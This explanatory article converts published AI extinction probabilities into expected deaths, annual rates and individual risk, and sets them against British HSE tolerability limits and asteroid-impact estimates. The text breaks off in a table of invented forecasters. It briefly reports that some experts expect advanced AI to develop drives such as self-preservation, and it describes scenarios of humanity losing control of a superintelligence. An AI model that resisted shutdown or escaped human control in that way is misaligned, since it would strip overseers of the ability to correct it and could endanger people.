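# Translating extinction probabilities into expected deaths, individual risk and F-N terms

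## Four ways to state a risk of death, and the limits regulators set

People who study the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) often express the worst of them as a single percentage, such as a 10% chance that AI causes human extinction. Safety regulators rarely use a bare percentage. They use expected deaths per year, one person's yearly chance of dying from the hazard, and diagrams of how often accidents of a given size happen. All three are calculated from the chance of an event and the number of people it would kill, so an extinction probability can be converted into these measures fairly easily and compared with the limits for chemical plants and nuclear power stations.

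British limits are convenient here because the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Great Britain's workplace safety regulator, has published both the numbers and its reasons for choosing them.

### One plant, four numbers

Suppose that 100 people live next to a chemical plant, that the plant has a 1 in 1,000 chance of exploding in any given year, and that an explosion would kill all 100. (The plant is invented, and so are its variants below.)

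The 1 in 1,000 is the probability of an explosion in one year, and the probability grows over longer periods. The chance of getting through one year without an explosion is 0.999, so the chance of getting through ten is 0.999 to the power of ten, or about 0.990. That leaves a chance of about 1% that the plant explodes within the decade. Over fifty years the chance is about 4.9%, slightly less than fifty times the yearly figure. Since "1 in 1,000", "1%" and "4.9%" all describe the same plant, a probability given without its period is close to useless. These figures hold only if the danger stays the same every year, which may well be false of an ageing plant.

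To get expected deaths, multiply the number who would die in each outcome by that outcome's probability, then add up the results. The plant has two outcomes in a year: 100 deaths with probability 0.001, and no deaths with probability 0.999. The total is 0.1 expected deaths a year. No actual year will have a tenth of a death in it, of course. The figure is an average over a very long run in which nearly every year passes without a death and a rare one brings 100. Safety engineers also know it as "potential loss of life" or "expectation value", the names in HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, a guide for inspectors of major chemical sites that HSE has since withdrawn. (COMAH stands for the Control of Major Accident Hazards Regulations; ALARP comes up below.)

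Individual risk is one person's chance of dying from a given hazard in a year. Every neighbour dies if the plant explodes, so each has an individual risk of 1 in 1,000. According to HSE's *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988), a British man of 20 had roughly a 1 in 1,100 chance of dying within a year from all causes. Moving in beside the plant would about double that chance.

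The answer depends heavily on whose risk it is. If another 9,900 people live in the same town but beyond the reach of the blast, the average risk across all 10,000 residents is only 1 in 100,000, though the neighbours are in as much danger as before. Regulators avoid this problem by calculating the risk to what HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001) calls a "hypothetical person", someone in a fixed relation to the hazard, such as the person most exposed to it. Assessing every real individual would take too much work, since people differ in age, build and habits. Without this approach, an employer could also keep dismissing and replacing the workers in a dangerous job, then argue that none of them had been exposed for long.

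Societal risk is the relation between how often accidents happen and how many people each one kills. It is usually shown as an F-N curve, which plots F, the yearly frequency of events that kill N or more people, against N. Our plant gives a single point, at N = 100 and F = 1 in 1,000, but a real site would give a whole curve because it has many possible accidents of different sizes. HSE's term "societal concern" is broader than societal risk and also covers public outcry, political reaction and loss of confidence in the regulator.

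Comparing several plants shows how the four numbers differ, which can be hard to see with only one plant.

| Plant | Expected deaths per year | Individual risk per year | F-N point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of killing all 100 neighbours | 0.1 | 1 in 1,000 | N = 100, F = 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 in 10 yearly chance of killing one of 100 neighbours, at random | 0.1 | 1 in 1,000 | N = 1, F = 1 in 10 |
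| 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of killing all 10,000 neighbours | 10 | 1 in 1,000 | N = 10,000, F = 1 in 1,000 |

Individual risk is identical in every row. A person living beside the plant with 10,000 neighbours is as likely to be killed as a person with 100 neighbours, although a hundred times as many people would die alongside them. Expected deaths are higher for the large community than for the small ones, but they are the same for a plant that kills one person every decade or so and a plant that kills a whole neighbourhood once in a thousand years. The F-N point is different in each of the three rows.

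### Unacceptable, tolerable, broadly acceptable

The British limits began with the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station. Sir Frank Layfield, who reported on the inquiry in 1986, recommended that HSE publish guidelines on tolerable levels of risk to workers and the public. HSE recalled that until then people had tended to leave industrial risk to experts, some of whom said openly that the public only wanted to believe there was no risk. HSE published the guidelines in 1988 and revised them in 1992, after a second inquiry, into a proposed station at Hinkley Point. In 2001 it extended them from nuclear power to all hazards covered by the Health and Safety at Work Act.

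The scheme depends on HSE's distinction between "tolerable" and "acceptable" risks. An acceptable risk is one people are willing to take pretty well as it is. People tolerate a risk when they live with it for the sake of some benefit, confident that somebody is controlling it properly, and keep reducing it where possible.

HSE represents levels of risk as a triangle, with the greatest at the top, divided into three regions. It rules out an activity whose risk falls in the top, unacceptable region, whatever the benefits, unless the operator can reduce the risk or there are exceptional reasons to continue. The broadly acceptable region, at the bottom, covers risks that people treat as trivial in their daily lives. The regulator usually asks for no further precautions there, though the law still requires operators to take any that are reasonably practicable. The tolerable region lies between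 these two, and most disputes in practice are about risks in it. People put up with these risks in return for jobs, cheaper goods or electricity, on condition that someone assesses the risks on the best available evidence, keeps them as low as reasonably practicable, and reviews them periodically.

For risks of death, HSE gives the boundaries as yearly individual risks:

| Boundary | Workers | Public |
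|---|---|---|
| Between unacceptable and tolerable | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Between tolerable and broadly acceptable | 1 in a million | 1 in a million |

The neighbours of the exploding plant face a 1 in 1,000 risk of death, ten times the limit for the public. Under this limit, the plant would have to become safer or close, however useful its product is.

### As low as reasonably practicable

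"As low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP) is the duty to keep reducing a risk until the cost of doing more is grossly disproportionate to the gain. The Act's phrase is "so far as is reasonably practicable", and HSE applies the same tests to both. In its guidance for chemical sites, HSE restated the duty as two questions for operators to ask themselves: what more can I do to reduce the risks, and why have I not done it?

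The word "grossly" means that an operator may have to pay for a safety measure that costs more than its benefit is worth. Suppose the operator of our plant has cut the yearly chance of an explosion to 1 in 20,000. Each neighbour's risk is now half the public limit, inside the tolerable region, and expected deaths are 0.005 a year. A new shut-off system would halve the danger, saving 0.0025 expected deaths a year. HSE's guidance valued preventing one death at about £1.65 million in 2008, which makes the saving worth about £4,100 a year. If the system costs £20,000 a year, nearly five times the benefit, it fails an ordinary cost-benefit test. Under ALARP the operator may well have to install it anyway. The guidance mentions a suggested maximum ratio of ten, and expects operators to pay more for a given reduction the closer they are to the unacceptable region. HSE conceded that it was unclear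 how the ratio should rise as the risk does, so no exact calculation can settle such a case. Above the limit, the operator has to reduce the risk almost irrespective of cost.

### Why the boundaries sit where they do

None of the boundaries comes from a formula. HSE defends one in a million by comparing it with the risk of death that everyone runs anyway, which it puts at about 1 in 100 a year, averaged over a lifetime. One in a million is a ten-thousandth of that. People already run risks at least this large when they use gas and electricity or travel by air. HSE adds that many such activities make life safer on the whole. Electricity, for example, kills about one person in a million each year but saves many more through heating, lighting and life-support machines.

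The limit for workers is close to the risk that HSE found in high-risk groups within relatively dangerous industries such as mining. It marks what a substantial category of workers might just tolerate for a large part of a working life. The limit for the public is ten times stricter because, unlike miners, who are paid for their work, the public has the risk imposed on it "in the wider interest of society", in HSE's words. When HSE drew up the scheme, road accidents killed over 5,000 people a year in Britain, or about 1 in 11,000 of a population of around 57 million. An industrial site at the public limit therefore adds roughly the same yearly risk of death for its most exposed neighbour as the roads did for the average person.

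These limits are generous to industry. HSE itself says they "rarely bite", because it derived them for the activities that are hardest to control and most industries do far better. In 1999/2000 the yearly risk of death at work was about 1 in 13,000 in agriculture, hunting, forestry and fishing (excluding sea fishing), 1 in 21,000 in construction and 1 in 389,000 in services. HSE also asks for much lower risks where reducing them costs little. Refusing permission for new houses costs much less than altering an existing plant or estate, so HSE advised against most new housing near major chemical plants wherever the yearly individual risk exceeded 10 in a million, a tenth of the public limit. A risk below the public limit of 1 in 10,000 may therefore still be too high, and HSE describes all these figures as guidelines to be used with common sense.

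### Fairness to one person, and many deaths at once

The case for an individual limit rests on fairness. HSE describes an "equity-based" way of regulating, which starts from the premise that everyone has an unconditional right to a certain level of protection. Weighing costs against benefits doesn't guarantee this, because it sets no upper limit on the risk to any one person. HSE's nuclear document gives the example of a dam, which endangers the people who live near it while people further away share the benefits. If enough people benefit, comparing only total costs and benefits could justify almost any danger to the few who live downstream.

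The equity-based approach, which sets fixed limits, also has critics. They say it pushes assessors towards unrealistic worst cases, so that they overestimate risks, alarm people and waste money. A third approach, insisting on the best available technology everywhere, would require furniture factories to be as clean as medicines factories. HSE combines all three approaches. It applies a fairness limit at the top of the triangle, relies mainly on weighing costs and benefits lower down, and supplements both with technical good practice.

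But if each person's risk is the same, a plant that could kill 100 people and one that could kill 10,000 are equally acceptable under an individual limit, so regulators also set societal limits. HSE observes that a hazard can pose a low risk to each individual while the total risk across the population is still more than society will tolerate, as the political response to a railway disaster shows. HSE therefore has a separate criterion for industrial accidents that kill 50 or more people at once. It also holds that society regards some consequences as "too extreme, however small the likelihood", to justify exposing anyone to the hazard.

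It is not fully settled whether 100 deaths in one accident are worse than 100 deaths in separate accidents, though these limits might suggest that it is. One approach gives each death more weight when it occurs in a large accident. HSE moved away from this in its guidance for chemical sites after research questioned the practice, and preferred to use unweighted expected deaths to judge how much an operator should do.

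Public concern doesn't always match the number of deaths. Gas killed about 1 in 1.5 million members of the British public a year in the late 1990s, a risk below the broadly acceptable level. HSE still took firm enforcement action, partly because some landlords were skipping cheap safety checks and their tenants, often young people, ran a higher risk than average.

### Whether the figures still hold in 2026

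HSE still relies on the 2001 scheme, unchanged, for workplaces in general, as it confirms in its current account of how it regulates. In June 2025 it was reviewing its ALARP guidelines for inspectors and moving the framework onto web pages, with "no intent to change the principles".

Nuclear power, where the scheme began, is less settled. A government-commissioned review in 2025, led by John Fingleton, found nuclear regulation slow and overly cautious. It recommended that the government, not individual regulators, define the national standard for tolerable risk, as Nuclear Engineering International reported. The energy minister, Shanks (2026), in *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025*, accepted the review's assessment and promised an independent expert panel on how the nuclear sector interprets the framework. The panel was to report by June 2026, according to Reed Smith's *UK government issues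 comprehensive reforms on nuclear regulation*, and the government also intended to define "grossly disproportionate" in law. By the end of September, some clarifications of risk definitions were over 90 days late, according to a think tank's finding reported by Wangmo (2026) in *Government ‘slow walking’ on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul*.

In the meantime the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which now oversees nuclear sites, has kept the boundaries from 2001 as the basis of its framework in the July 2026 draft of its *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities*. The upper boundary for an individual's risk of death from radiation accidents is 1 in 10,000 a year, and the lower is 1 in a million. Accidents that kill 100 or more people have separate, much stricter boundaries of 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10 million a year for the site as a whole. ONR (2026) plans to publish the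 final text by the end of the year and to revise the risk framework once the panel has reported, so the nuclear figures could still change.

In the draft, ONR tells its inspectors not to seek further improvements at all below the lower boundary, which is firmer than HSE's "not usually". Because the framework was developed from actual industrial data, a risk estimate should be a realistic best estimate if it is to be compared directly with the limits. An operator should not justify a short period of high risk solely by averaging it over a longer one.

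### Choosing a measure

Which measure to use depends on who is asking. A family thinking of buying a house beside the plant needs the individual risk, which is each person's chance of being killed by an accident there in a year. An official deciding which of two plants to make safer with a fixed budget should compare expected deaths, to see how many lives the money would save on average. A government that fears a disaster too large for its hospitals needs an F-N curve, which shows how often to expect an accident of at least that size. Anyone who wants to know whether the explosion will happen before some date, such as the plant's closure in thirty years, needs the probability over that period, which is about 3% for this plant.

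## Preparing a published estimate: outcome, time horizon and annual rate

The chemical plant example gave a yearly chance of an explosion and a fixed number of neighbours who would die. Published estimates of AI risk rarely include both. Many leave it unclear how many people would die, and some give no time period. Anyone converting one of these estimates has to fill the gaps with assumptions, which can easily change the result tenfold.

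### How many people "doom" would kill

Researchers often give their estimate as a "p(doom)", the probability that AI ends in disaster for humanity, but they disagree on what counts as a disaster. Some mean literal extinction, as Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* explained in September 2026, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has put a 25% chance on things going "really, really badly", which could cover many different outcomes.

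"Existential risk" is no more precise for this purpose. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) defines it as a threat from which humanity could never recover its full potential. This includes extinction, but also a permanent totalitarian regime under which billions of people might go on living.

To convert an estimate like this into a number of deaths, we also need s, the average share of people killed if the outcome happens. This is 1 for extinction and a weighted average for a mixture of outcomes. Suppose, using invented figures, a 5% estimate combines a 3% chance of extinction with a 2% chance that humanity permanently loses power, with a tenth of all people dying in the process. Then s is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.1, or 0.64, and each person's chance of being killed is 3.2% instead of 5%.

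Few published estimates give this breakdown, so s is usually a guess. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined OpenAI's board in September 2026, wrote that "most people could die" if humanity permanently lost control of a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any person). This suggests an s above one half in the bad cases, though "could" also allows for a much lower value.

Literal extinction is very hard to cause. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, described his team's search for ways AI could do it. The team concluded that even launching every nuclear warhead in the world would probably leave survivors. Engineered pathogens were a plausible threat, but an AI would still have to reach the communities that isolated themselves. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000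 alive. Those survivors barely change the count of deaths, since s would be 0.9999, but they can greatly change the probability of extinction. A forecaster who thinks the last survivors are nearly impossible to reach will give extinction a low probability while still expecting terrible disasters.

An estimate of extinction risk can be much lower than an estimate of catastrophe risk. The Forecasting Research Institute collected both in its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, and published the AI results in a post written with Rose Hadshar. Some participants were "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions over a year or two. Their median forecast was 0.38% for AI causing human extinction by 2100 and 2.13% for AI causing a catastrophe, which the organisers defined as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. On these figures, more than four-fifths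 of the catastrophe risk comes from disasters short of extinction, which an extinction probability leaves out.

### By when, and on what condition

Public estimates often don't specify a time period. Axios reported that Geoffrey Hinton puts the chance of extinction from AI at 10–20% and that Elon Musk has gone as high as 20%, but gave no time period for either estimate. A 15% chance is equivalent to about 1.6% a year over the next decade, or 0.16% a year over the next century.

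Many estimates also depend on a condition, usually that somebody builds advanced AI. After the tournament, the organisers asked participants further questions. The superforecasters who answered had earlier given a median of 0.225% for extinction from AI by 2100. When told to assume that artificial general intelligence (AI that can fully substitute for human labour, or that changes the economy as profoundly) arrives by 2070, they gave 1%. Under the same assumption, but with a deadline of 2200, they gave 3%. Someone could quote any of these figures as "the superforecasters' estimate".

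The unconditional probability of extinction is the conditional probability multiplied by the chance that the condition holds, plus the chance that the condition fails and extinction happens anyway. If extinction has a 1% chance given general AI by 2070, general AI by 2070 has a 25% chance, and there is no risk otherwise, the unconditional probability is 0.25%. The chance of general AI by 2070 affects this result as much as the conditional risk does, and people who dispute the risk are often disputing how soon the technology will arrive.

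### Turning it into a yearly rate

British tolerability limits are yearly, so the last step is to find the annual rate. Suppose the chance of extinction is the same every year, and call it r. As with the chemical plant, the chance of getting through T years is then (1 − r)^T. If the probability over the whole period is p, then (1 − r)^T equals 1 − p, which rearranges to:

r = 1 − (1 − p)^(1/T)

A 10% probability over ten years gives an annual rate r of about 1.05%, because 0.9 to the power of one-tenth is 0.9895. Dividing 10% by ten gives 1%, which is close enough for most purposes. Division becomes less accurate as the probability rises. For 50% over ten years, the annual rate is 6.7%, but division gives 5%.

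The formula is exact if the annual rate is constant, but that assumption fits AI poorly. A 5% chance over 100 years comes to 0.05% a year. If all the danger fell within five of those years, perhaps the years in which companies first build systems more capable than themselves, the chance over the century would still be 5%, but the rate during those five years would be 1%, about twenty times the average. A regulator who looked only at the average would miss this. ONR's draft rule against relying solely on averages addresses the same problem at nuclear sites.

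The superforecasters clearly didn't believe in a constant risk. They gave separate forecasts for 2030, 2050 and 2100, and the same formula gives a rate for each stretch between those dates:

| Period | Median chance of extinction from AI by the end of it | Annual rate within the period |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 to 2030 | 0.0001% | about 1 in 8 million |
| 2030 to 2050 | 0.03% | 1.5 in 100,000 |
| 2050 to 2100 | 0.38% | 7 in 100,000 |

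These rates are rough, because the median forecaster on one question may not be the median forecaster on another. But the rate after 2050 is more than 500 times the rate before 2030. The flat average over the 78 years, 4.9 in 100,000 a year, therefore overstates the risk the superforecasters expected in the 2020s and understates the risk they expected in the second half of the century.

One can also argue against annualising the estimate at all. Freitas Groff (2023), in *AI Reference Classes*, separates risks that recur each year, such as the chance of extinction from an asteroid, from risks that attach to a single event, such as the chance that a given asteroid kills everyone once it hits. If the danger from AI lies mostly in building the first superintelligence, it is a single-event risk, and the yearly figure is that one risk spread over the years in which the event might happen. But regulators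 set yearly limits, and published estimates seldom include a year-by-year profile, so a constant rate is the usual fallback and should be read as an average over its period.

### The four worked cases

The worked cases run from a safety researcher's one in ten to a sceptic's one in ten million. Here they are with their annual rates, calculated with the formula above:

| Whose estimate | Outcome | Probability and period | Annual rate |
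|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, September 2026 | AI kills all humans | "above 10%" in ten years, taken as 10% | 1.05 in 100 |
| Median AI researcher, autumn 2023 | AI causes human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 5% in 100 years | 5.1 in 10,000 |
| Median superforecaster, 2022 | AI causes extinction or leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive | 0.38% by 2100 (78 years) | 4.9 in 100,000 |
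| A sceptic, in an online discussion | Human extinction | 1 in 10 million in ten years | 1 in 100 million |

The highest rate is about a million times the lowest.

Hubinger leads alignment science at Anthropic, which is research into making AI systems do what people intend. The estimate came in a reply to Jacob Coxon, a colleague who had just resigned in public and accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives. "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade," Hubinger wrote, in the post quoted by Fox LA's *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'*. The outcome and period are unusually clear, but "above 10%" has no upper limit, and reading it as 20% instead of 10% would roughly double the annual rate, from 1.05% to 2.2%. Hubinger also called the risk from present models low and said the danger lies in superintelligence that arises when AI systems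 improve themselves. The risk in the first year is therefore presumably well under 1.05%, and the risk in later years must be higher for the total to reach 10%. If all the risk fell in the last five years, the annual rate in those years would be 2.1%.

The researcher figure comes from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), an autumn 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had recently published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. A random 655 of them gave a probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" within 100 years. The median was 5% and the mean 14.4%, because a minority gave very high answers. The question covers disempowerment as well as extinction, so setting s to 1 assumes that disempowerment always kills everyone. The 5% is therefore an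 upper estimate of the median researcher's probability of extinction alone.

Only 15% of the people contacted for this survey took part, and those already worried about AI may have been more willing to answer. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* linked the survey to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with its resources and has come to see AI as a threat to humanity's existence. The movement's critics say this focus draws attention away from present harms such as discrimination and loss of privacy. Grace and colleagues caution that their respondents, though experts in AI, have no known skill at forecasting.

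The tournament included superforecasters for their forecasting skill. From June to October 2022, 80 of them and 89 experts discussed the questions in teams, wrote out their reasons and revised their numbers. For the distant dates, which nobody can check for decades, the organisers rewarded people for predicting one another's forecasts. Those who did this best tended to give lower risks. That might be a sign of good judgement, or superforecasters may simply know what their friends think, since they are a small group who often talk to each other.

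The tournament's AI experts gave a median of 3% for extinction by 2100, about eight times the superforecasters' figure. That is 3.9 in 10,000 a year, quite close to the researcher survey. Selection could explain part of the gap between the two groups. A reader discussing the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* pointed to the finding that about 42% of the tournament's experts, but 9% of the superforecasters, had attended an effective altruism meetup. Answers within the two groups varied far more than the medians suggest. Excluding a few people who answered exactly zero, the 5th percentile was about one in a million and the 95th was 37%.

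The sceptic's figure is an informal guess. A typical mammal species lasts about a million years, which suggests a one in a million chance of extinction each year, or one in 100,000 over a decade. The sceptic cuts this risk by a factor of 100 because humans live all over the globe and seem much less likely to be wiped out by competitors or changes in climate, the usual causes of mammal extinction. The result covers extinction from every cause, so it is an upper limit on the risk from AI. It is also not very stable, since similar reasoning in another discussion gave one in ten million *a year*, ten times the rate in the table.

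One objection is that mammals are the wrong comparison. For nearly all of the past million years no species had any significant technology, so we can learn little from that record about what happens when one species builds something more intelligent than itself. The extinction of the other human species after *Homo sapiens* spread might be a better guide, and it suggests a higher risk. The sceptic does name evidence that would justify a far higher number, such as an AI catastrophe that killed a million people in a year, or a quantitative model with inputs drawn from real data.

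### How the question changes the answer

Part of the variation comes from the way people are asked. Grace and colleagues put three versions of the extinction question to different random groups:

| Version of the question | Number answering | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause extinction or severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| The same, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
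| Human inability to control advanced AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |

The third version describes a narrower event than the first, because losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction. Its probability therefore can't be higher, yet the median answer was twice as high, presumably because the wording made respondents think of a specific story. Adding a 100-year deadline didn't change the median, which suggests either that most respondents expect any catastrophe to come within a century or that they didn't think hard about the date. The survey's annual rate depends on that deadline, because calculating it requires a number of years to divide by.

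The tournament's organisers found a much larger effect when they questioned members of the public. College graduates gave a median of 5% for extinction in one version of the question and about 1 in 15 million in another. The second version asked for odds instead of a percentage and listed examples of very unlikely events, so it isn't clear which change mattered more. An employee of the institute, speaking personally, expected superforecasters and experts to be less easily swayed, since they are used to probabilities or already had a view. That seems likely, but the gap of about 750,000 times could shrink a great deal and still exceed the difference between the survey and the tournament.

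This is a reason not to rely on the second decimal place in "0.38%", but it doesn't show that the numbers are meaningless. Grace and colleagues found that people who had thought more about AI risk tended to give higher figures, which makes it hard to dismiss the 5% as something respondents made up on the spot.

### Newer surveys and forecasts

Two of the four cases are now old. The tournament's forecasts closed on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the researcher survey is three years old. The survey's organisers ran it again in 2024, but in October 2025 AI Impacts' *FAQ* still listed those results as "coming soon". Meanwhile, AI systems have done well enough to win the International Mathematical Olympiad, more than a decade earlier than forecasters predicted in 2021.

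The same people might give higher risks today, but past answers don't clearly support this. Grace and colleagues found that, between 2022 and 2023, the year by which researchers gave machines a 50% chance of being able to do every task better than humans moved from 2060 to 2047, while their median answers on extinction stayed at 5% and 10%.

Recent work has done more to explain the disagreement than to produce a new consensus figure. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, the journal version of the tournament results, reported that four months of argument, with rewards for persuading others, barely moved either side. The Forecasting Research Institute then brought together 22 people chosen because they disagreed. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%.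 (The outcome here is again wider than extinction.)

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts about their beliefs instead of asking for a probability. Their answers fell into two clusters. One group sees AI as a tool that people can switch off if it misbehaves, while the other expects advanced systems to develop their own drives, including self-preservation. The least worried experts tended to know least about AI safety research, though people who find a subject unconvincing may well read less about it. About 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are overstated, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both.

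The highest survey figures come from a public talk at Harvard in March 2026, where Nate Soares argued that superintelligence would kill everyone. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, used the researcher survey's wording but told people to assume that AI companies would carry on largely unimpeded. Among the 89 people who answered both before and after the talk, the median rose from about 50% to about 70%. They had chosen to attend, and the added assumption probably raised their estimates, so the result can't stand in for an updated survey of researchers. Of the ten who called themselves experts, however, two lowered their estimates and none raised them.

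Individual estimates in 2026 cover nearly the whole range from zero to one. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who works on AI safety, has given 99.99%, according to Axios. Yann LeCun, an AI pioneer, considers doom far less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Published figures for the same person can also differ. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) lists Hinton at 50%, while Axios reported 10–20%. Hinton told CNN that anyone who gives such a probability is "just making a wild guess", which is one reason to doubt whether these numbers should be compared with engineering limits.

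## Calculating expected deaths

Once an estimate has a clear outcome, a period and an annual rate, converting it into expected deaths takes a single multiplication:

expected deaths = p × s × N

Here p and s are the probability and the average share of people killed, as before, and N is the world population of 8 billion. The probability over the whole period gives expected deaths for that period, and the annual rate gives expected deaths per year. With s set to 1, so that everyone dies, the four worked cases come out like this:

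| Case | Expected deaths over the whole period | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|
| Hubinger: 10% in ten years | 800 million | 84 million |
| Median AI researcher: 5% in 100 years | 400 million | 4.1 million |
| Median superforecaster: 0.38% in 78 years | 30 million | 390,000 |
| Sceptic: 1 in 10 million in ten years | 800 | 80 |

Multiplying 84 million expected deaths a year by ten gives 840 million, which is too high because the yearly figure applies only if everyone is still alive when the year begins. On Hubinger's estimate, there is a 9% chance that AI will have killed everyone before the tenth year starts, so the expected deaths in that year, seen from today, are 76 million. Adding up all ten years this way gives 800 million.

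Setting s to 1 is right for Hubinger, who was talking about the death of all humans. For the superforecasters, whose question allowed for up to 5,000 survivors, it overstates the total by at most 19 expected deaths. It matters a lot for the AI researchers, because the 400 million total is based on treating permanent disempowerment as if it killed everyone. If half of their 5% is extinction and the other half is disempowerment that kills nobody, the total falls to 200 million, or about 2 million a year. If disempowerment instead kills a tenth of humanity, the same split gives 220 million.

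### Compared with other causes of death

About 63 million people died of all causes in 2025, according to Our World in Data. Road crashes killed 1.16 million of them, as the World Health Organization reported in *Road deaths fall by 21% globally* (2026).

Hubinger's probability gives 84 million expected deaths a year, a third more than the deaths from all other causes combined. The researchers' probability gives 4.1 million, about three and a half times annual road deaths, and the superforecasters' gives 390,000, about a third of road deaths. The sceptic's gives 80, roughly the number of people who die on the world's roads every 36 minutes. AI therefore ranges from the leading cause of expected death in the world to a very minor one, depending on whose probability we use.

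The road figure is an estimate of deaths that have already happened, whereas the AI figures come from multiplying opinions about the probability of extinction by 8 billion people. The comparison also treats all deaths alike, although many people who die of other causes are old and would have had few years left.

### Whole period, per year or per decision

Hubinger's total is twice the researchers' total, but Hubinger's yearly figure is twenty times theirs because Hubinger's estimate covers a tenth of the time. Both comparisons are correct, but the yearly figure is the one to compare with yearly deaths from other causes. Comparing 800 million deaths over a decade with 63 million in one year would make AI look ten times worse than the estimate implies.

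The superforecasters' figure of 390,000 expected deaths a year is an average. The expected number rises from about 1,000 a year before 2030 to 120,000 a year between 2030 and 2050 and 560,000 a year after that.

Some people count expected deaths per decision instead. Joseph Miller, who has argued for protests to pause AI development, wrote on a forum that a 1 in 10,000 chance of extinction from each new GPT model from OpenAI would be acceptable, given the benefits of AI. Another member multiplied this by 8 billion people to get 800,000 expected deaths per model, and called the idea "wild". A third replied that any choice between existential risks puts large numbers of lives at stake, so the 800,000 figure means little on its own.

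The third member has a point, because Miller partly hoped that AI would reduce other dangers. If a new model lowered the chance of extinction from a pandemic by 2 in 10,000, it would prevent 1.6 million expected deaths and cause 800,000, so releasing it would be the safer choice. The 800,000 is still useful, because it is how many expected deaths from other risks the model would have to prevent to break even. Expected deaths also add up over repeated releases. Five such models a year would cause 4 million expected deaths a year, about the same as the researchers' figure.

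### Disasters that leave survivors

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that a disaster could kill billions of people and still fall short of extinction. A full count of expected deaths also has to include such disasters, which can easily add more to the total than extinction does.

This is what happened when scientists made the same calculation for asteroids. Clark Chapman and David Morrison published a well-known assessment of the danger in *Nature* in 1994. Morrison, Chapman and Slovic (1993), in *The Impact Hazard*, a draft book chapter, set out the reasoning. They looked for the smallest impact that would cause a global catastrophe, which they defined as the death of more than a quarter of humanity. An asteroid about 2 km across would probably do it, by throwing up enough dust to cool the planet and ruin harvests. They assumed that such an impact would kill 1.5 billion people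 and happen about once every 500,000 years:

1.5 billion deaths ÷ 500,000 years = 3,000 deaths per year

That made the risk of being killed by an impact about the same as the risk of dying in an aeroplane crash, according to Ball's press report at the time, *Beware bolts from the blue*.

Morrison and colleagues did the same calculation for an impact like the one that wiped out the dinosaurs. It would kill nearly everyone, about 5 billion people at the time, but it happens only about once in 100 million years, so it adds 50 expected deaths a year. The smaller impact kills less than a third as many people but happens 200 times as often, so its expected deaths are 60 times as high, and counting only extinction would leave out nearly all of the expected deaths.

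These asteroid figures were rough. Scientists could use craters on the Moon to estimate how often impacts happen, but the size of asteroid needed for a global catastrophe was so uncertain that the interval between such impacts could be anywhere from 100,000 years to several million. That range gives between a few hundred and 15,000 expected deaths a year.

Chapman (2004), in *The hazard of near-Earth asteroid impacts on earth*, later put the estimate much lower, at about 1,000 deaths a year, because astronomers now thought there were fewer large asteroids and that it took a bigger one to cause global effects. Chapman expected the figure to drop to about 150 once a telescope survey had found 90% of the large ones, assuming that none of these was on course to hit the Earth. Expected deaths depend on what people know, so the survey would lower the total without changing the asteroids. An asteroid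 that astronomers have tracked and ruled out adds nothing to the total. AI researchers have no equivalent of the Moon's craters or the telescope survey, so their estimates are harder to correct.

For AI, the superforecasters' answers give a rough idea of how many expected deaths a calculation leaves out if it counts only extinction. Their median probabilities of 2.13% for a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity and 0.38% for extinction leave roughly 1.75% for catastrophes with survivors. If each of these killed just a tenth of humanity, they would add 14 million expected deaths to the 30 million from extinction. If they killed half of humanity on average, they would add 70 million, and extinction would account for less than a third of the total.

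In the forum exchange about Miller's 1 in 10,000, one member argued for a much larger addition, assuming that AI disasters follow the same pattern as wars, in which a death toll ten times as large is about 40 times as rare. On that assumption, a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing everyone implies 68 million expected deaths per model rather than 800,000.

That figure is far too high. The calculation extends the pattern to smaller disasters until their probability reaches 100%, at 25 million deaths, so it implies that every new model is certain to kill at least 25 million people. Applying the pattern only to disasters that kill at least a tenth of humanity gives about 7 million expected deaths. Even this may be too high, because the pattern makes such a disaster 40 times as likely as extinction, while the superforecasters' medians make it less than six times as likely.

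### Combining experts who disagree

Two of the worked cases use the median of a group, so the figure of 400 million expected deaths is right for a person who believes the median answer of 5%. Someone who wants to give everyone's answer equal weight should use the mean.

Five invented forecasters show why:

| Forecaster | Probability of extinction | Expected deaths if this forecaster is right |
|---|---|---|
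| A | 0.01% | 800,000 |
| B | 0.1% | 8 million |
| C | 1% | 80 million |
| D | 5% | 400 million |
| E | 50% | 4 billion |

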